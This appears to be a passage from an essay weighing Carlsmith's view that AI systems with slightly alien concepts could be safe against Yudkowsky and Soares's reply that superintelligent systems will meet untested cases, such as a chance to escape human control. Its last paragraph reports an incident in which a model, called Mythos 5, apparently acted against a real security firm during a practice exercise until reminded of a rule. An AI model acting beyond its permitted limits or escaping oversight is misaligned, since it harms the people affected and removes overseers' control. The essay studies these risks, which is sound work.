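3. Rejecting an option requires only that the system classify it correctly, and classifying tolerates imperfect concepts better than maximising does.
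4. So a system with somewhat alien concepts could be safe, as long as it classified correctly the dangerous options that it actually met.

Carlsmith illustrates the third step with cats. A program can recognise photographs of cats reliably even if its concept of a cat differs from ours in odd cases, but it might produce something very strange if asked to create the most cat-like image possible. He then imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Whether the system is safe depends on which cases those are. People also disagree about honesty in borderline cases, and a person can trust two friends whose concepts of it differ slightly.

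Sellars would probably accept part of this, since he locates values in shared intentions rather than in a picture of the best future. But a system that avoided lies because of a different value that also ruled out lying would behave like honest people without sharing their reasons. It would not be respecting honesty, though it might still be safe.

Carlsmith himself raises some of the following objections. A system pursuing a long-term goal may find a harmful way to achieve it that its prohibitions don't cover. A prohibition on lying may also stop constraining the system in an ontological crisis. And people will find it harder to predict what a system with alien concepts will do.

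The strongest reply comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that safety depends on exactly the cases where training gives the least guidance. They say today's systems only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligent system would meet them constantly because it would have so many more options. Honesty and schmonesty agree in training by definition, so good behaviour there is no evidence of how a system will behave where the two differ. A photograph of an unfamiliar cat still resembles other cat photographs, but the chance to escape human control may be unlike anything a system has faced before.

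Carlsmith answers that the change need not be so abrupt. Developers could make a system more capable while it has no dangerous options, test it extensively at that level, and only then give it more freedom. He also thinks the argument proves too much if it relies only on the fact that many concepts fit the same training data, since machine learning often generalises well to new cases. These answers are reasonable for systems not far beyond today's, but less convincing for a system whose options its testers could not understand, and Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in machines smarter than people. In his next essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he argues that it is important for AI systems to reason about philosophical questions in a human-like way, which qualifies his tolerance of alien concepts.

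The Mythos 5 incident offers evidence for both sides of this dispute. The situation was only mildly unusual, a practice exercise with a faulty connection, yet Anthropic had never tested one with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution, and its pre-release checks gave no warning. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares on how easily testers miss the case that matters. But the model's concepts were not alien. It could tell a real company from a fictional one, and it stopped when a reminder of the rule was the last thing it had read. The security firm would have been better protected if the model had kept acting on its concept for three more steps, even if that concept had been alien.
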